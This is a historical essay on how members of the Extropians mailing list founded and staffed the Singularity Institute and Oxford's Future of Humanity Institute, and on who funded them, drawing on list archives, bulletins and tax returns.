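# People and money from the Extropians to the AI risk institutions

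## Who the Extropians were and how links are traced

The Extropians were a group of transhumanists, most of them libertarians, that formed in California in the late 1980s and talked mostly on an email list. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. The group was never large, and its institute closed in 2006. But several people from the list went on to found or staff the first organisations concerned with catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), and technology investors later paid for much of that work.

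One participant described such a chain herself. In September 2000 Sabine Atkins (2000), in *Introducing another Atkins*, told the Extropians list that she had subscribed at the end of 1998, had met her husband Brian there, and was now a director of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a new nonprofit. Until then she had mostly read the list and seldom posted. She and Brian founded the institute with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a fellow subscriber then aged twenty, whose project it was. A wiki chronology, Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, dates the founding to 27 July 2000 and gives Sabine's surname at the time as Stoeckel, so the couple may have married after the founding, though they had met on the list before it.

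### The journal, the institute and the conferences

Max More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor, studied at Oxford and moved to Los Angeles in 1987 for a doctorate in philosophy. There he met another graduate student, Tom W. Bell, who wrote under the name Tom Morrow. Bell coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, and in autumn 1988 the two printed 50 copies of the first issue of a journal with that title, according to Reason's *How 1990s Libertarians Laid the Groundwork for Cryptocurrency*. More's principles for the movement were boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. He took the idea of spontaneous order, which arises from free exchange without anyone planning it, from the economist Friedrich Hayek.

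The Extropians' list of principles changed over time. In *Re: The Extropian Principles* (1996), Hal Finney, a programmer who worked on the encryption software PGP, reported rereading some very old posts and finding that the list had included "Cooperative Diversity" but neither intelligent technology nor spontaneous order. By the later 1990s, though, politics separated Extropians from other transhumanists. Nick Bostrom, a young philosopher at the London School of Economics, wrote in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy* (1997) that, as a rule of thumb, every extropian is a transhumanist, but extropianism adds the doctrine that something like anarcho-capitalism is a good thing, which many transhumanists did not believe.

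More and Bell set up the Extropy Institute in 1990, and the email list followed in 1991. By March 1997, a year's membership cost $30 in the United States, or $100 for a "sustaining" member. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) listed benefits including a newsletter, discounts on books and conferences, and "access to the Extropian social and intellectual network".

The Extropy Institute also ran five conferences between 1994 and 2001, each called Extro, and its *Support our future* preserves their programmes. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote at the first. Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer from MIT, gave it in 1995, and Eric Drexler, whose books had made nanotechnology famous, gave it in 1997. Max More gave it himself in 1999, and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil did in 2001. A 2001 panel called "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence" included Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg,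 a Swedish transhumanist who later worked at Oxford.

In March 1995 the Institute had about 360 paid-up members, and another 500 people were on the list, according to *The Tomorrow People*, McClellan's (1995) magazine feature for the *Observer*. The Institute's office was a room upstairs in More's apartment. More conceded that it was just scraping by, and the Los Angeles members whom McClellan met had gathered to discuss what to do about it. *The Extropian Creed*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, says the Extropians' magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997. Both figures could be right, since subscribers need not have been members, but McClellan's is the better guide to the size of the active circle.

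The Extropians were not a rich group either. When a writer in 2000 described them as wealthy transhumanists who put massive sums into research, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) replied, in *Re: Another Post-humanity Critique*, "If only it were true." The large donors of later years therefore had to come from somewhere else or get rich first.

On 3 May 2006 the Institute's president, Natasha Vita-More (2006), told members in *ANNOUNCE* that the board had voted unanimously to close the Institute because it considered the mission "essentially completed". The list continued after the closure.

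### Neighbouring bodies

Three other organizations drew on many of the same people. Drexler was chairman of the Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit that promoted nanotechnology, and still held that title when McCullagh (2003) circulated *Eric Drexler on nanotechnology warnings*. Foresight's Christine Peterson spoke at the Extro conferences of 1997 and 1999. In turn, Yudkowsky rushed out a new version of his design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, in May 2000 in time for a Foresight gathering.

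Bostrom started the World Transhumanist Association with the British philosopher David Pearce. In October 1997 he told the Extropians' mailing list that he was about to meet Pearce to plan a British association. The plan soon grew, and in February 1998 he announced a world association on the same list (*Announcement*, 1998) and asked for volunteers to build its web pages and design a logo. Its stated aim was to make transhumanism a mainstream academic discipline, and its mission statement covered the risks of new technologies as well as the benefits. Membership was free, and members did not have to accept a libertarian creed.

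SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", was Yudkowsky's email list. It opened in February 2000 for people who wanted to discuss superintelligent AI and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential). Sabine Atkins had already read Samantha Atkins's messages on SL4 when she welcomed her to the Extropians list.

The Extropians also overlapped, more loosely, with the cypherpunks, who wanted to protect privacy through cryptography. On the eve of the first Extro conference, Russell Whitaker (1994), in *PARTY*, invited "Extropians, cypherpunks, and other fellow travellers" to his house in Cupertino, whether or not they had tickets.

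### Who was really on the list

Popular accounts tend to repeat the same famous members. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a search tool for the archive, copies its list of names from Wikipedia: Julian Assange, Bostrom, Wei Dai, Drexler, Finney, Hanson, Todd Huffman, Minsky, Kurzweil, Nick Szabo and Yudkowsky. The evidence is much stronger for some of these names than for others, so this section goes through the people who matter later.

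Dated messages exist for five of them. Finney was posting in August 1996 and wrote that he had joined five years earlier. Yudkowsky was there by November 1996, aged seventeen. In *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote to a technologist whose interview other subscribers had read in *Fortune*, because they had talked about inviting him and nobody had done it. Yudkowsky told the technologist that human history would end in less than thirty years. Bostrom's posts include those of 1997 and 1998 already described. Hanson took part from 1991 but never adopted Extropianism as a creed, so a subscription alone doesn't show what someone believed. Timelines' *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists threads that Wei Dai, a cryptographer and programmer, started on the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003 and on SL4 from 2002 to 2008.

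Sandberg's connection rests mainly on the conference programmes. He gave a talk on extending memory and intelligence in 1997 and sat on panels in 1999 and 2001. In 2014 he also contributed recollections of the list's old debates on cryptography to an article by Giulio Prisco, a member since the 1990s, which Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* reprints. Prisco himself remembers Szabo, a computer scientist, supplying expert technical detail on the list alongside Finney and Wei Dai. That is a friendly witness writing long afterwards, but Szabo's two talks at the 2001 conference back him up at least as far as the circle goes. (What these three had to do with the origins of cryptocurrency belongs to the later history of donors.)

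The claim about Drexler is vaguer. Reason reports that he joined "the extropian community" soon after it began, and he certainly gave the 1997 keynote, but neither fact shows that he was a regular on the list. Goertzel is not on the Wikipedia roll. His essay shows that he knew the movement and its literature, but not that he belonged to it. He became the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2007.

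The two most famous names, Minsky and Kurzweil, were honoured guests. Minsky gave a keynote, joined a 1997 panel with Hanson on whether AI would arrive gradually or as a singularity, and was a keynote contributor to an online summit in 2004. Kurzweil spoke in 2001, when his website was also a sponsor, and took part in the same online summit. Goertzel counts both among the well-known names "behind the movement". Conference programmes don't show whether either man ever posted to the list.

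The archive can't fully answer it either. It holds some 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, but the public part begins only in 1996. Before that, the list was open only to paying members, who were not allowed to copy posts to outsiders. When Yudkowsky learned in June 1999 that the early years were unpublished, and supposedly not even saved, he compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria in *Re: Nextropians* (1999). More (1999) replied under the same heading that he had practically everything since 1991 or 1992, and that he believed a couple of others did too. Those copies were private. Among the few items from the closed years to reach outsiders are the list statistics that Wilson (1994) forwarded in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, which cover a quiet period when 21 people posted 24 messages. A dated post therefore proves that someone took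 part, but a person missing from the archive may still have been on the list, particularly if they are said to have been there early.

### The Vinge discussion of 1998

The list was most useful when it got these people arguing with one another. In August 1998 Hanson invited every subscriber to a two-week debate on the singularity, the expected point at which someone creates smarter-than-human intelligence and change outruns human prediction. The concept came from Vernor Vinge, a professor and science fiction writer. Hanson (1998) wrote in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* that he had asked 34 people for comments of up to 1,500 words and 13 had sent them. Vinge was due to reply by 1 September, after which he, the commentators and anyone else could continue the discussion publicly.

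This establishes what was planned, but not who attended. Subscribers were certainly discussing the singularity that September, and some of their ideas were practical. One subscriber, den Otter, had argued for watching the key technologies closely and getting rich "by any effective means" to set up a research facility for superintelligence. Another, Mitchell Porter, responded by creating a new mailing list, as den Otter (1998) quoted him in *Singularity mailing list* on 8 September. Two years later a research institute for superintelligence did exist, but a similar idea on the same list is weak evidence that den Otter's proposal led to it.

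By December, two future founders were disputing the matter directly. Yudkowsky had argued that nobody knows what the objective morality is, and that the right course was to bring about the singularity regardless. In *Re: Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?*, Bostrom (1998) replied that people already know some simple moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture the innocent for a little fun. If it is also good that people now alive should survive, he argued, that has to count when deciding how hard to push for the singularity. If a one-year delay would greatly raise everyone's chances of survival, he thought the right thing would be to wait the year.

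Three days later they were discussing how to control such a machine. Bostrom (1998) proposed defining a moral system that puts great value on human survival, then giving the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the definition was wrong, and described a future in which an overly rigid rule kept people alive forever and forbade them even to relieve their boredom. Bostrom answered that safeguards could reduce that risk, such as a clause letting humans overrule the other laws by democratic decision. Yudkowsky also held that it would be immoral to make sure the machines were kind to humans. They agreed to disagree on that, and Bostrom mentioned that he hoped to spend the Christmas holiday writing a paper on controlling a superintelligence.

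The thread shows that Bostrom and Yudkowsky knew each other's views before either had an institute, and that they disagreed on the central point. Yudkowsky later changed his mind. Timelines dates his realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003. Bostrom's arguments may have contributed, but an exchange in 1998 followed by a change of view some years later doesn't establish that they did.

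### Three kinds of link

Some writers go much further. Jon Evans, in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1*, traces today's AI risk movement, effective altruism (a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good) and the birth of Bitcoin to one teenager's decision to join a mailing list. Shared membership alone can't support this claim about influence. The archive has 2,000 authors, so two people could be on the list for years without reading each other's posts. To test such claims, it helps to separate three kinds of link, because each needs different evidence.

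A personal tie means that the same person belonged to both the earlier circle and the later body. The best proof is a document like Sabine Atkins's email signature, which listed her as a director of the Singularity Institute and a member of the Extropy Institute. Bostrom and Drexler are also personal ties. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, according to its *FHI Final Report*, and the EA Forum's *Eric Drexler* lists Drexler as a former senior research fellow there. Such ties show how acquaintances and ideas could have travelled, but not that the earlier circle approved of the later body. In September 2000 Vita-More asked on the list whether the Singularity Institute meant to do research or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky replied that it was doing neither and was there to build the superintelligence. Brian Atkins (2000) quoted this reply in *Re: Simplify!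 A modest proposal*.

A funding tie means that money passed between the two sides. It is stronger evidence than a shared subscription because giving costs something, but its strength depends on what the record contains. For example, the programme of the 2001 Extro conference lists the Singularity Institute as a sponsor but gives no amount. Sponsors sometimes contribute services instead of money, so the entry shows only that the institute gave some support. Even when the size of a gift is known, it does not show where the donor first heard of the cause or whether the recipient would have acted differently without the money. A matching grant, in which a donor promises to equal other people's gifts up to a stated sum, also provides some evidence about those other donors.

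A shared venue is a documented meeting place, such as a conference, a party or a thread on the list. It proves that two people had the chance to meet or, where there is only an advance programme, that somebody planned for them to. It doesn't show whether they got on. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, and Minsky, one of the most eminent men in AI, were once at the same Foresight event, which would appear as a line between them on a diagram of the network. According to Yudkowsky's *Re: Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Minsky snapped at him. Rumours of a fight then spread, and Yudkowsky complained in *Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky* that the rumours were affecting people who had been considering him as a speaker.

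## The founding and first funding of the Singularity Institute

On 1 September 1999, Yudkowsky, then 19, asked the Extropians list how the Extropy and Foresight Institutes had started. In *History of ExI and Foresight?* (1999), he asked who had founded them, how big the first group was, where any early funders came from, how they found volunteers, and what their charters looked like. He supposed that readers could guess why he wanted to know, but asked them not to take the message as a promise.

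He doesn't seem to have learned much. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), finished a few months later, he complained that real figures on the cost of running a nonprofit were "amazingly difficult to find", and that a detailed history of Foresight would have made the document much easier to write. The plan is still the best record of what he meant to build and who he thought would pay for it.

### The plan and the founders

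Yudkowsky had already begun to gather supporters. In March 1999 he launched a smaller email list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the singularity, and recruited for it among the Extropians. In *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999) he warned applicants that he might turn them down. According to Timelines, members of the smaller list first heard of the plan on 17 September, about two weeks after his question, and he posted the full version to both lists on 1 January 2000.

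The plan budgeted the institute's growth in stages. Setting up an institute with legal status and a board but no income would cost between $1,000 and $12,000. Starting real work would take about $100,000, and Yudkowsky wanted $300,000 available so the project could survive three years. That would pay for two programmers, one to write a new programming language called Flare and Yudkowsky himself to work on the AI. Later stages would take $10 million and then between $100 million and $1 billion. He said even the orders of magnitude were guesses. His only real comparison was Foresight, which had spent $404,000 in 1997.

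He expected the money to come from private foundations and wealthy individuals. He thought foundations might be the best source at the start, and he hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would take up the cause in the long run. He did not count on small donors, because even charities that ask for small gifts typically get 80% of their funding from a few large ones.

But large donors also worried Yudkowsky. In his "nightmare scenario", the board consists of funders who thought the singularity sounded cool but never took it seriously. When the machine is nearly ready, they lose their nerve or meddle in its design, demanding something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Yudkowsky also did not want to run the organisation. He wrote that he was "extremely reluctant" to act as founder, and asked readers to send him anyone with the energy, charisma and organising talent he felt the job needed.

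Brian and Sabine Atkins solved part of this problem. They could pay, they shared the aim, and they came from the same mailing list, so they were unlikely to be nervous funders. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a blog's copy of a Wikipedia article, calls them Internet entrepreneurs. That description fits Brian better than Sabine, who introduced herself to the list in September 2000 as a foreign language correspondent from Bavaria who was switching to web development. She had moved to the United States only in July, the month of the founding. The couple's money was therefore probably Brian's, though neither explained on the list where it came from.

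They incorporated the institute in Georgia. By September Yudkowsky had marked large parts of the plan obsolete, partly because the institute now existed and partly because he had changed his mind about the technology. He had thought it would take a whole industry and thousands of open-source volunteers to build the AI, but now he thought a small private team might manage it. This also made a small institute look more adequate to the task.

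The institute could not offer donors a tax deduction until the following spring. On 8 April, in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (2001), Yudkowsky told the Extropians that the institute was now a recognised public charity and would take donations by cheque or PayPal. Foresight published a longer announcement from Yudkowsky (2001), whom it listed as a Senior Associate. So the institute made its first public requests for money through the Extropians and Foresight, the two organisations whose history Yudkowsky had asked about in 1999.

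### From speeding up AI to making it safe

The institute, called MIRI since 2013, states on its website that its founders aimed to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The early documents support this. The 1999 recruiting notice described Singularitarians as people interested in bringing about the singularity "as fast as possible".

Yudkowsky was in a hurry to build AI because he believed that nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule, would lead to wars that could wipe out humanity. He thought nanotechnology had at least an even chance of arriving by about 2010, while AI, at the current rate, would not arrive until about 2020. The plan was to bring AI forward to 2010, or preferably 2005, so that a superintelligence would exist in time to prevent the catastrophe. The institute's founders were concerned with existential risk from the beginning, but they saw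 AI mainly as the remedy.

Yudkowsky also estimated the value of reaching the singularity sooner. In October 2000, when the Extropians were arguing about whether to give money to the Extropy Institute, he supposed that it would spend $1 million over its lifetime and contribute 0.01% to a good outcome. With about six billion people alive, that comes to 600,000 lives, or six lives for every ten dollars. He got the same answer by supposing that the institute's work made the singularity happen four days sooner, which implies about 150,000 avoidable deaths a day. On this arithmetic, the one-year delay that Bostrom had been willing to accept in 1998 would lead to more than 50 million deaths, so it would have to make the singularity much safer to be worthwhile.

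Samantha Atkins, who was not related to the founders, objected that it was not at all clear that reaching the singularity would save billions of lives rather than destroy them. Brian Atkins replied that Yudkowsky meant a friendly singularity, and that AI researchers who never had such discussions might do "clueless stuff" that was much more likely to end badly.

The founders were concerned with safety from the start. In its tax return for 2000, the institute said its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and it kept that wording until 2006. "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are benevolent. He later changed his mind about how hard it would be to make an AI friendly, and about whether that problem had to be solved before anyone started building one.

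In April 2001 the institute studied three subjects, including Friendly AI, and its long-term purpose was still to "directly implement the Singularity". That June it published *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's long work on the subject. In July, before the theory was finished, it began work on tools by launching the Flare programming language under the developer Dmitriy Myshkin. It cancelled the project in 2003.

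By May 2004 the institute had reversed its order of work. In its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, Emerson (2004) described a policy of not starting any project with major potential for existential risk until there was proof that the result would be good for all of humanity. He reported that the AI design was nearly complete, but that the project would have to wait for the theory of friendliness, which still needed a great deal of work.

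The priority therefore changed between mid-2001 and spring 2004. The most likely cause is that Yudkowsky changed his mind about machine morality, which Timelines places between 2000 and 2003. Building a sufficiently intelligent machine quickly is the main priority if it would work out what is right and do it, but could be catastrophic if it wouldn't.

In the same bulletin, the institute still gave its old aim, accelerating the singularity, as part of its reason for working on AI. It was also recruiting programmers for its own AI and had two confirmed team members, one of them Yudkowsky. It did not add the word "safe" to its official statement of purpose until 2007, when it also added the aim of fostering a wider research community.

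The new order of work also meant that the institute had to fund years of theory, in practice by paying one person, before it could build anything that might impress a donor.

### The Atkinses' support and the crisis of 2002

Before the founding, Yudkowsky had written that his work would soon have to become "very part-time" unless he found funding. Brian and Sabine Atkins paid for a research fellowship of $24,000 a year and let him live rent-free on property they owned. His statement is unusually direct evidence of what their support achieved. He might well have gone on writing about AI without it, but by his own account he could not have done so full-time for long.

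The arrangement also made the institute's only paid researcher dependent on one household. On 7 November, Yudkowsky (2002) passed on a message from Brian Atkins to the Extropians in *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*. Brian wrote that he and Sabine could no longer support the institute materially because of "a long series of personal financial issues". They would stay on the board, and he stressed that they had not changed their minds about the work.

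Yudkowsky reassured readers that he was in no immediate financial danger. He had some savings, and an unnamed earlier major donor had paid for another four months of the fellowship, starting that November. At the old rate that would be $8,000. He thought he would need about $32,000 a year to replace both the stipend and the housing. He could survive on $24,000, but would probably have to give up conferences. If no money came, he would live on his savings until they ran dangerously low, then look for a job that left him enough mental energy to do some work on the singularity. He said he would count that as a failure, since the work could not realistically be done part-time.

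Most of the letter is about where to find a new donor. By then he had lost much of his earlier hope in foundations. He wrote that the big ones had interests too narrow for a project that fitted no category, that their funding cycles were so long that no money would arrive for many months, and that they were run by committees "whose members are afraid of looking foolish to each other". The third problem didn't depend on whether the project was any good. A committee member who privately found the idea plausible would still have to defend it to colleagues, whereas someone giving away their own money would not.

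He therefore asked for lists of small foundations controlled by one or two founders, who could make quick decisions without answering to anyone. He thought individuals were even more likely to provide funding. He wanted names of people who were both reachable and interested, and asked subscribers not to tell him it would be nice if Bill Gates stepped in. Ashoka was the only large organisation he considered a good prospect. He had already asked someone to consider nominating him, and he begged subscribers not to spoil his chances by flooding Ashoka with nominations.

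The institute still had money during the crisis. Brian Atkins pointed out that donations were still accumulating in its main fund. But Yudkowsky was both a research fellow and a director, and the institute had a policy of paying his fellowship only from gifts that donors had specifically released for that purpose. The law did not require this policy. The institute had adopted it itself, presumably so that nobody could accuse a director of living on the general donations. As a result, the institute could be solvent while its main activity was about to stop.

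Brandon Reinhart's *SIAI—An Examination* (2011) reviews the institute's tax returns from 2002 onwards and reports grants to Yudkowsky for AI research in each year from 2002 to 2005. The fellowship thus continued in some form, although the returns as Reinhart describes them do not show who replaced the Atkinses as funders in 2003. In April of that year, Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the institute needed an executive director.

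### New staff and the donor list of 2004

The institute announced Tyler Emerson as its executive director on 4 March 2004, filling the role that Yudkowsky had tried to give away in his plan. Emerson described his focus as nonprofit management, marketing, leadership and "relationship fundraising", and had no background in AI. He set out to build a larger and more cohesive community that could pay for the research. His earlier history is less clear, and the Timelines page still lists "who is Tyler Emerson?" among its open questions. His later fundraising is much better documented, because it includes Peter Thiel's first gift.

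Michael Anissimov followed as advocacy director on 7 April, after volunteering for the institute for two years. His job was to write for a wider audience and represent the institute at conferences. Christian Rovner had been coordinating the volunteers since September 2002, and they met in an online chat room every Sunday evening. Emerson thanked nine people by name, including Rovner and Anissimov, for their help in March and April.

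In his bulletin of May 2004, Emerson also described a two-step matching drive to pay Yudkowsky. Major donors would pledge up to $10,000 between them. Once the institute had secured the pledges, it would open a 90-day appeal to everyone else, for a possible total of $20,000. All of it would go towards what Emerson called a "subsistence salary". Because he stated this at the outset, the drive fitted the rule about earmarked gifts. Even the full $20,000 would have been less than one year of the old fellowship. When the bulletin went out, the institute had one pledge, $2,000 from Jason Joachim, and could not yet start the appeal.

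The fundraising seems to have gone well in the end. *Singularity Institute* puts the amount raised between July and October at $35,000, but it is a copied encyclopedia article and so a weak source for this figure.

The same bulletin named everyone who had given in March and April, apart from one anonymous donor, and printed the amounts. If each monthly donor paid in both months, the gifts total $9,160.

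| Donor | Gift | Total for two months | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwin Evans | $7,000 | $7,000 | 76.4% |
| Mikko Rauhala | $1,200 | $1,200 | 13.1% |
| Jason Joachim | $150 a month | $300 | 3.3% |
| David Hansen | $100 a month | $200 | 2.2% |
| Michael Wilson | $200 | $200 | 2.2% |
| Anonymous | $200 | $200 | 2.2% |
| Jason Abu-Aitah, Aaron McBride and Ashley Thomas | $10 a month each | $60 | 0.7% |

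Evans gave more than three times as much as the other eight donors put together. He and Rauhala gave about 90% of the money, whereas Yudkowsky had predicted that a few large donors would give 80%. The regular gifts came to $280 a month, or $3,360 a year, which would have covered about seven weeks of the old fellowship. Without Evans, the institute would have received $2,160 in two months, a rate of roughly $13,000 a year, which is a little more than half of what the Atkinses had paid in cash.

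The list covers only two months, so a single large gift can distort it, but it does show how little money was involved. A gift of $7,000 could make one person the institute's most important donor in that period, and the institute could hardly have replaced that money with $10 subscriptions.

### The tax returns

The tax returns suggest that the institute was no poorer than usual in the spring of 2004. For 2003 it filed the short Form 990-EZ, which the IRS's *Form 990-EZ* (2003) limited to organisations with gross receipts under $100,000 and total assets under $250,000. Its income that year must therefore have been below $100,000. It also filed the short form for 2000, 2002 and 2004, which suggests a similar scale. Its actual income in these years may have been far below the limit.

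Reinhart gives a firmer figure for the end of 2004, when the institute held about $32,450, almost exactly what Yudkowsky had estimated for one year of his own support. Reinhart also found that the institute took in more than it spent in every year he examined except 2008, so it seems to have stayed small by spending only what it had. He was a sympathetic reader who was deciding whether to donate and concluded that he should, but he also listed the errors he found in the returns.

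One of these errors makes the next year's finances hard to interpret. Reinhart calculated that the institute ended 2005 with $165,284, but it reported only $95,105 at the start of 2006. He thought the most likely explanation was that it had not fully recorded about $72,000 of programme expenses. Even the lower figure was nearly three times the balance a year earlier, and the institute's future was becoming less dependent on a few thousand dollars. For 2005 the institute also switched to the full Form 990, possibly because its receipts had passed the limit for the short form.

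The institute also declared in its returns that it had used no public funds for Yudkowsky's grants, because he was an officer. That is consistent with a fellowship paid by the Atkinses, but harder to reconcile with the 2004 matching drive, in which the institute asked the public for his salary. Perhaps it did not count earmarked gifts as public funds.

### How many of them came from the lists

The founders all came from the Extropians list, so the case for a personal tie is as strong as it could be. The first funding tie is just as clear, because the Atkinses provided the money.

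There is less evidence after 2002. Emerson posted his bulletin to SL4, Yudkowsky's own list, and had announced Anissimov's appointment there too, so SL4 is a documented channel between the staff and their supporters. But Emerson did not say how any of the nine donors, or most of the volunteers, had found the institute. Some may have been longtime subscribers, and others may have come through the website or a friend. Being named in a bulletin on SL4 doesn't prove that someone read the list, let alone that they had belonged to the Extropians.

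The institute also kept up older connections in other ways. Anders Sandberg, by then science director at the Swedish think tank Eudoxa, endorsed the institute in the bulletin, calling its research a "bold attempt" to explore the limits of intelligence. The institute also sponsored TransVision 2004, the World Transhumanist Association's conference in Toronto, where the advertised speakers included Bostrom and Natasha Vita-More. The bulletin does not give the amount of the sponsorship, which the institute took on while it was seeking a subsistence salary for its researcher.

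Of the early donors, Evans remained important the longest. He was giving the institute thousands of dollars before Thiel or Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, gave it anything. In the winter of 2010 to 2011, Evans and Tallinn offered to match up to $125,000 in gifts to the institute. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* describes him as a cofounder of Linc Global and lists him among the few donors who have each given at least $500,000. He also became the organisation's unpaid chairperson, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

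## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford

On the most generous reading of its accounts, the Singularity Institute had about $165,000 at the end of 2005. That year Nick Bostrom obtained nearly ten times as much from one donor for a new research group at Oxford University, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). He had built an academic career since arguing with Yudkowsky on the Extropians list in 1998.

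### From the list to an Oxford fellowship

Bostrom grew up in Sweden and left school early to study at home. Ough (2025) writes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, a book about people who try to prevent global disasters, that Bostrom decided in 1989 to devote his life to study after taking a library book of German philosophy to a forest clearing. He earned degrees in Gothenburg and Stockholm, mostly in philosophy, logic and physics, and moved to London in 1996.

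His Extropian posts date from his student years there, when he was also beginning to write for philosophers. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists an article in the journal *Extropy* in October 1998 and another in *Mind*, a leading philosophy journal, the following year. He dates the World Transhumanist Association to 1997, the year before he announced it. The association did not provide a living, and the only gift he records for it is $10,000 from a private donor in 2004.

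Bostrom's thesis was about observation selection effects, which arise when evidence is skewed because someone has to exist to observe it. The philosopher Robert Nozick chose it for a series of outstanding dissertations. Bostrom taught at Yale from 2000 to 2002. In 2003 he came to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy on a postdoctoral fellowship from the British Academy.

By then Bostrom was publishing on transhumanist subjects in academic journals too. His 2002 paper on existential risks had appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which he had edited in the 1990s. In 2003 he published "a transhumanist perspective" on genetic enhancement in the *Journal of Value Inquiry*, and a paper in *Utilitas* on what humanity loses by delaying its expansion into space. In the *Utilitas* paper he continued the argument he had started with Yudkowsky about whether to wait for safety.

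### How James Martin came to pay for it

James Martin had no known tie to the Extropians. He studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s, wrote more than a hundred books and lived on his own island in Bermuda. The Independent reported that he made his fortune by lecturing, writing and consulting on information technology.

Times Higher Education reported that Martin had promised Oxford £670,000 a year for an Institute for Science and Civilisation, where Bostrom held a fellowship in 2005 and 2006. In June 2005, Martin made a much larger gift to found the James Martin 21st Century School, which later became the Oxford Martin School. He also produced a documentary in which Bostrom appeared.

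Bostrom learned of the plans for the School from Julian Savulescu, another young Oxford philosopher interested in human enhancement. They had been teaching together since 2004, when they gave a graduate lecture series called "Human Enhancement, Artificial Beings, and the Future of Humanity". Savulescu told him that Martin intended to fund research on the future, and Bostrom took his case to the university's development office. He therefore heard about the funding through an Oxford colleague, not through the Extropians, although transhumanists also cared about human enhancement.

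Former staff trace the gift to a donor dinner where the university seated Bostrom next to Martin, who was captivated by Bostrom's explanation of existential risk and transhumanism. Ough marks this story as second-hand. Martin died in 2013, and Bostrom says there was no single turning point, though he can't remember which dinner happened when. The two men may well have dined together, but the only evidence that a dinner led to the gift is hearsay.

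Accounts of the size of Martin's gift also differ. Ough puts it at more than £70 million. Physics Today's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005) gives £60 million, or $100 million, and *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it* (Newman, 2010) gives the same dollar figure. Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin* calls the gift the largest in the university's history of more than 900 years. Bostrom records that FHI received $1,632,000 from Martin in 2005. This was about 1.6% of $100 million, and enough to fund a few people for three years. Bostrom also records $300,000 from an unnamed private donor that year.

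Martin told The Independent that he wanted leading thinkers to work on problems that "could threaten the future of humanity itself". He also thought university researchers had become too specialised. The School was supposed to cover subjects as ordinary as global warming and shorter working hours, and FHI's job within it was to look for more distant issues that cut across the others. Bostrom's proposal fit views Martin already held, and there is no sign that Bostrom had to convert him to transhumanism first.

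Yudkowsky had concluded in 2002 that his best hope was a rich individual who could decide without a committee. Martin was such a donor, but he was giving to Oxford, and only researchers there could benefit. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), the institute's official history, explains why ordinary academic funders would have been a poor substitute. They prefer work with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and FHI began with none of these. Sandberg therefore thinks Martin's role "cannot be overstated". He spent eighteen years at the institute and admits that his account is not unbiased, but the early accounts support him on this point.

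### Who came from the list and who did not

In its first years, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. One was Anders Sandberg, who had spoken at the Extro conferences. He had a doctorate in computational neuroscience and had just finished working on an exhibition about the brain. At his interview in Oxford in July 2005, he explained some neuroscience to the philosophers on the panel and mentioned that he could also design websites. He got the job, arrived the following January, and lodged with Bostrom in the house of Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of the time.

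The old acquaintance may have helped Sandberg hear of the post or stand out. It could hardly have been enough on its own, because faculty members from outside the institute sat on the appointment panels, and the institute's researchers had to produce work that other academics would recognise. Sandberg's training also fitted FHI's first large project, on improving human thinking.

Eric Drexler joined later. Ough describes him as an early hire and an Extropian, but Sandberg dates his arrival to 2011, when the institute was six years old. He stayed until it closed, working on nanotechnology and then on AI. Robin Hanson, who had organised the 1998 debate on the singularity, was a research associate, a looser affiliation than a staff post. Wei Dai, also from the list, attended a workshop on cryptographic technologies that FHI held in 2016, but that isn't evidence that he worked there.

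Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, reached FHI by a different route. The philosopher Peter Singer changed his life by arguing that anyone who would ruin a coat to save a drowning child should also spend the price of the coat to save a child far away. Ord pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. In 2009 he and a graduate student, William MacAskill (then Will Crouch), met for coffee in a graveyard and talked for five hours. They went on to found Giving What We Can, whose members give a tenth of their income to effective charities, and Ord became one of the founders of effective altruism. Bostrom had picked him early, and the two published a paper together in 2006.

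Most later staff came by similar routes or through academic hiring. Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey joined in 2011 and 2012 to work on technical AI safety. Allan Dafoe, a professor who studied how governments and companies might manage AI, arrived in 2017. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt ran a two-year scheme for young researchers from 2018. Neither Ough nor Sandberg connects any of them with the Extropians.

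In early 2006, at least two of the four people doing research at FHI came from the Extropian circle. At its peak, shortly before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff, of whom only Bostrom, Sandberg and Drexler are known to have come from that circle. Ties to the Extropians mattered most when the institute was small and Bostrom was choosing its subjects.

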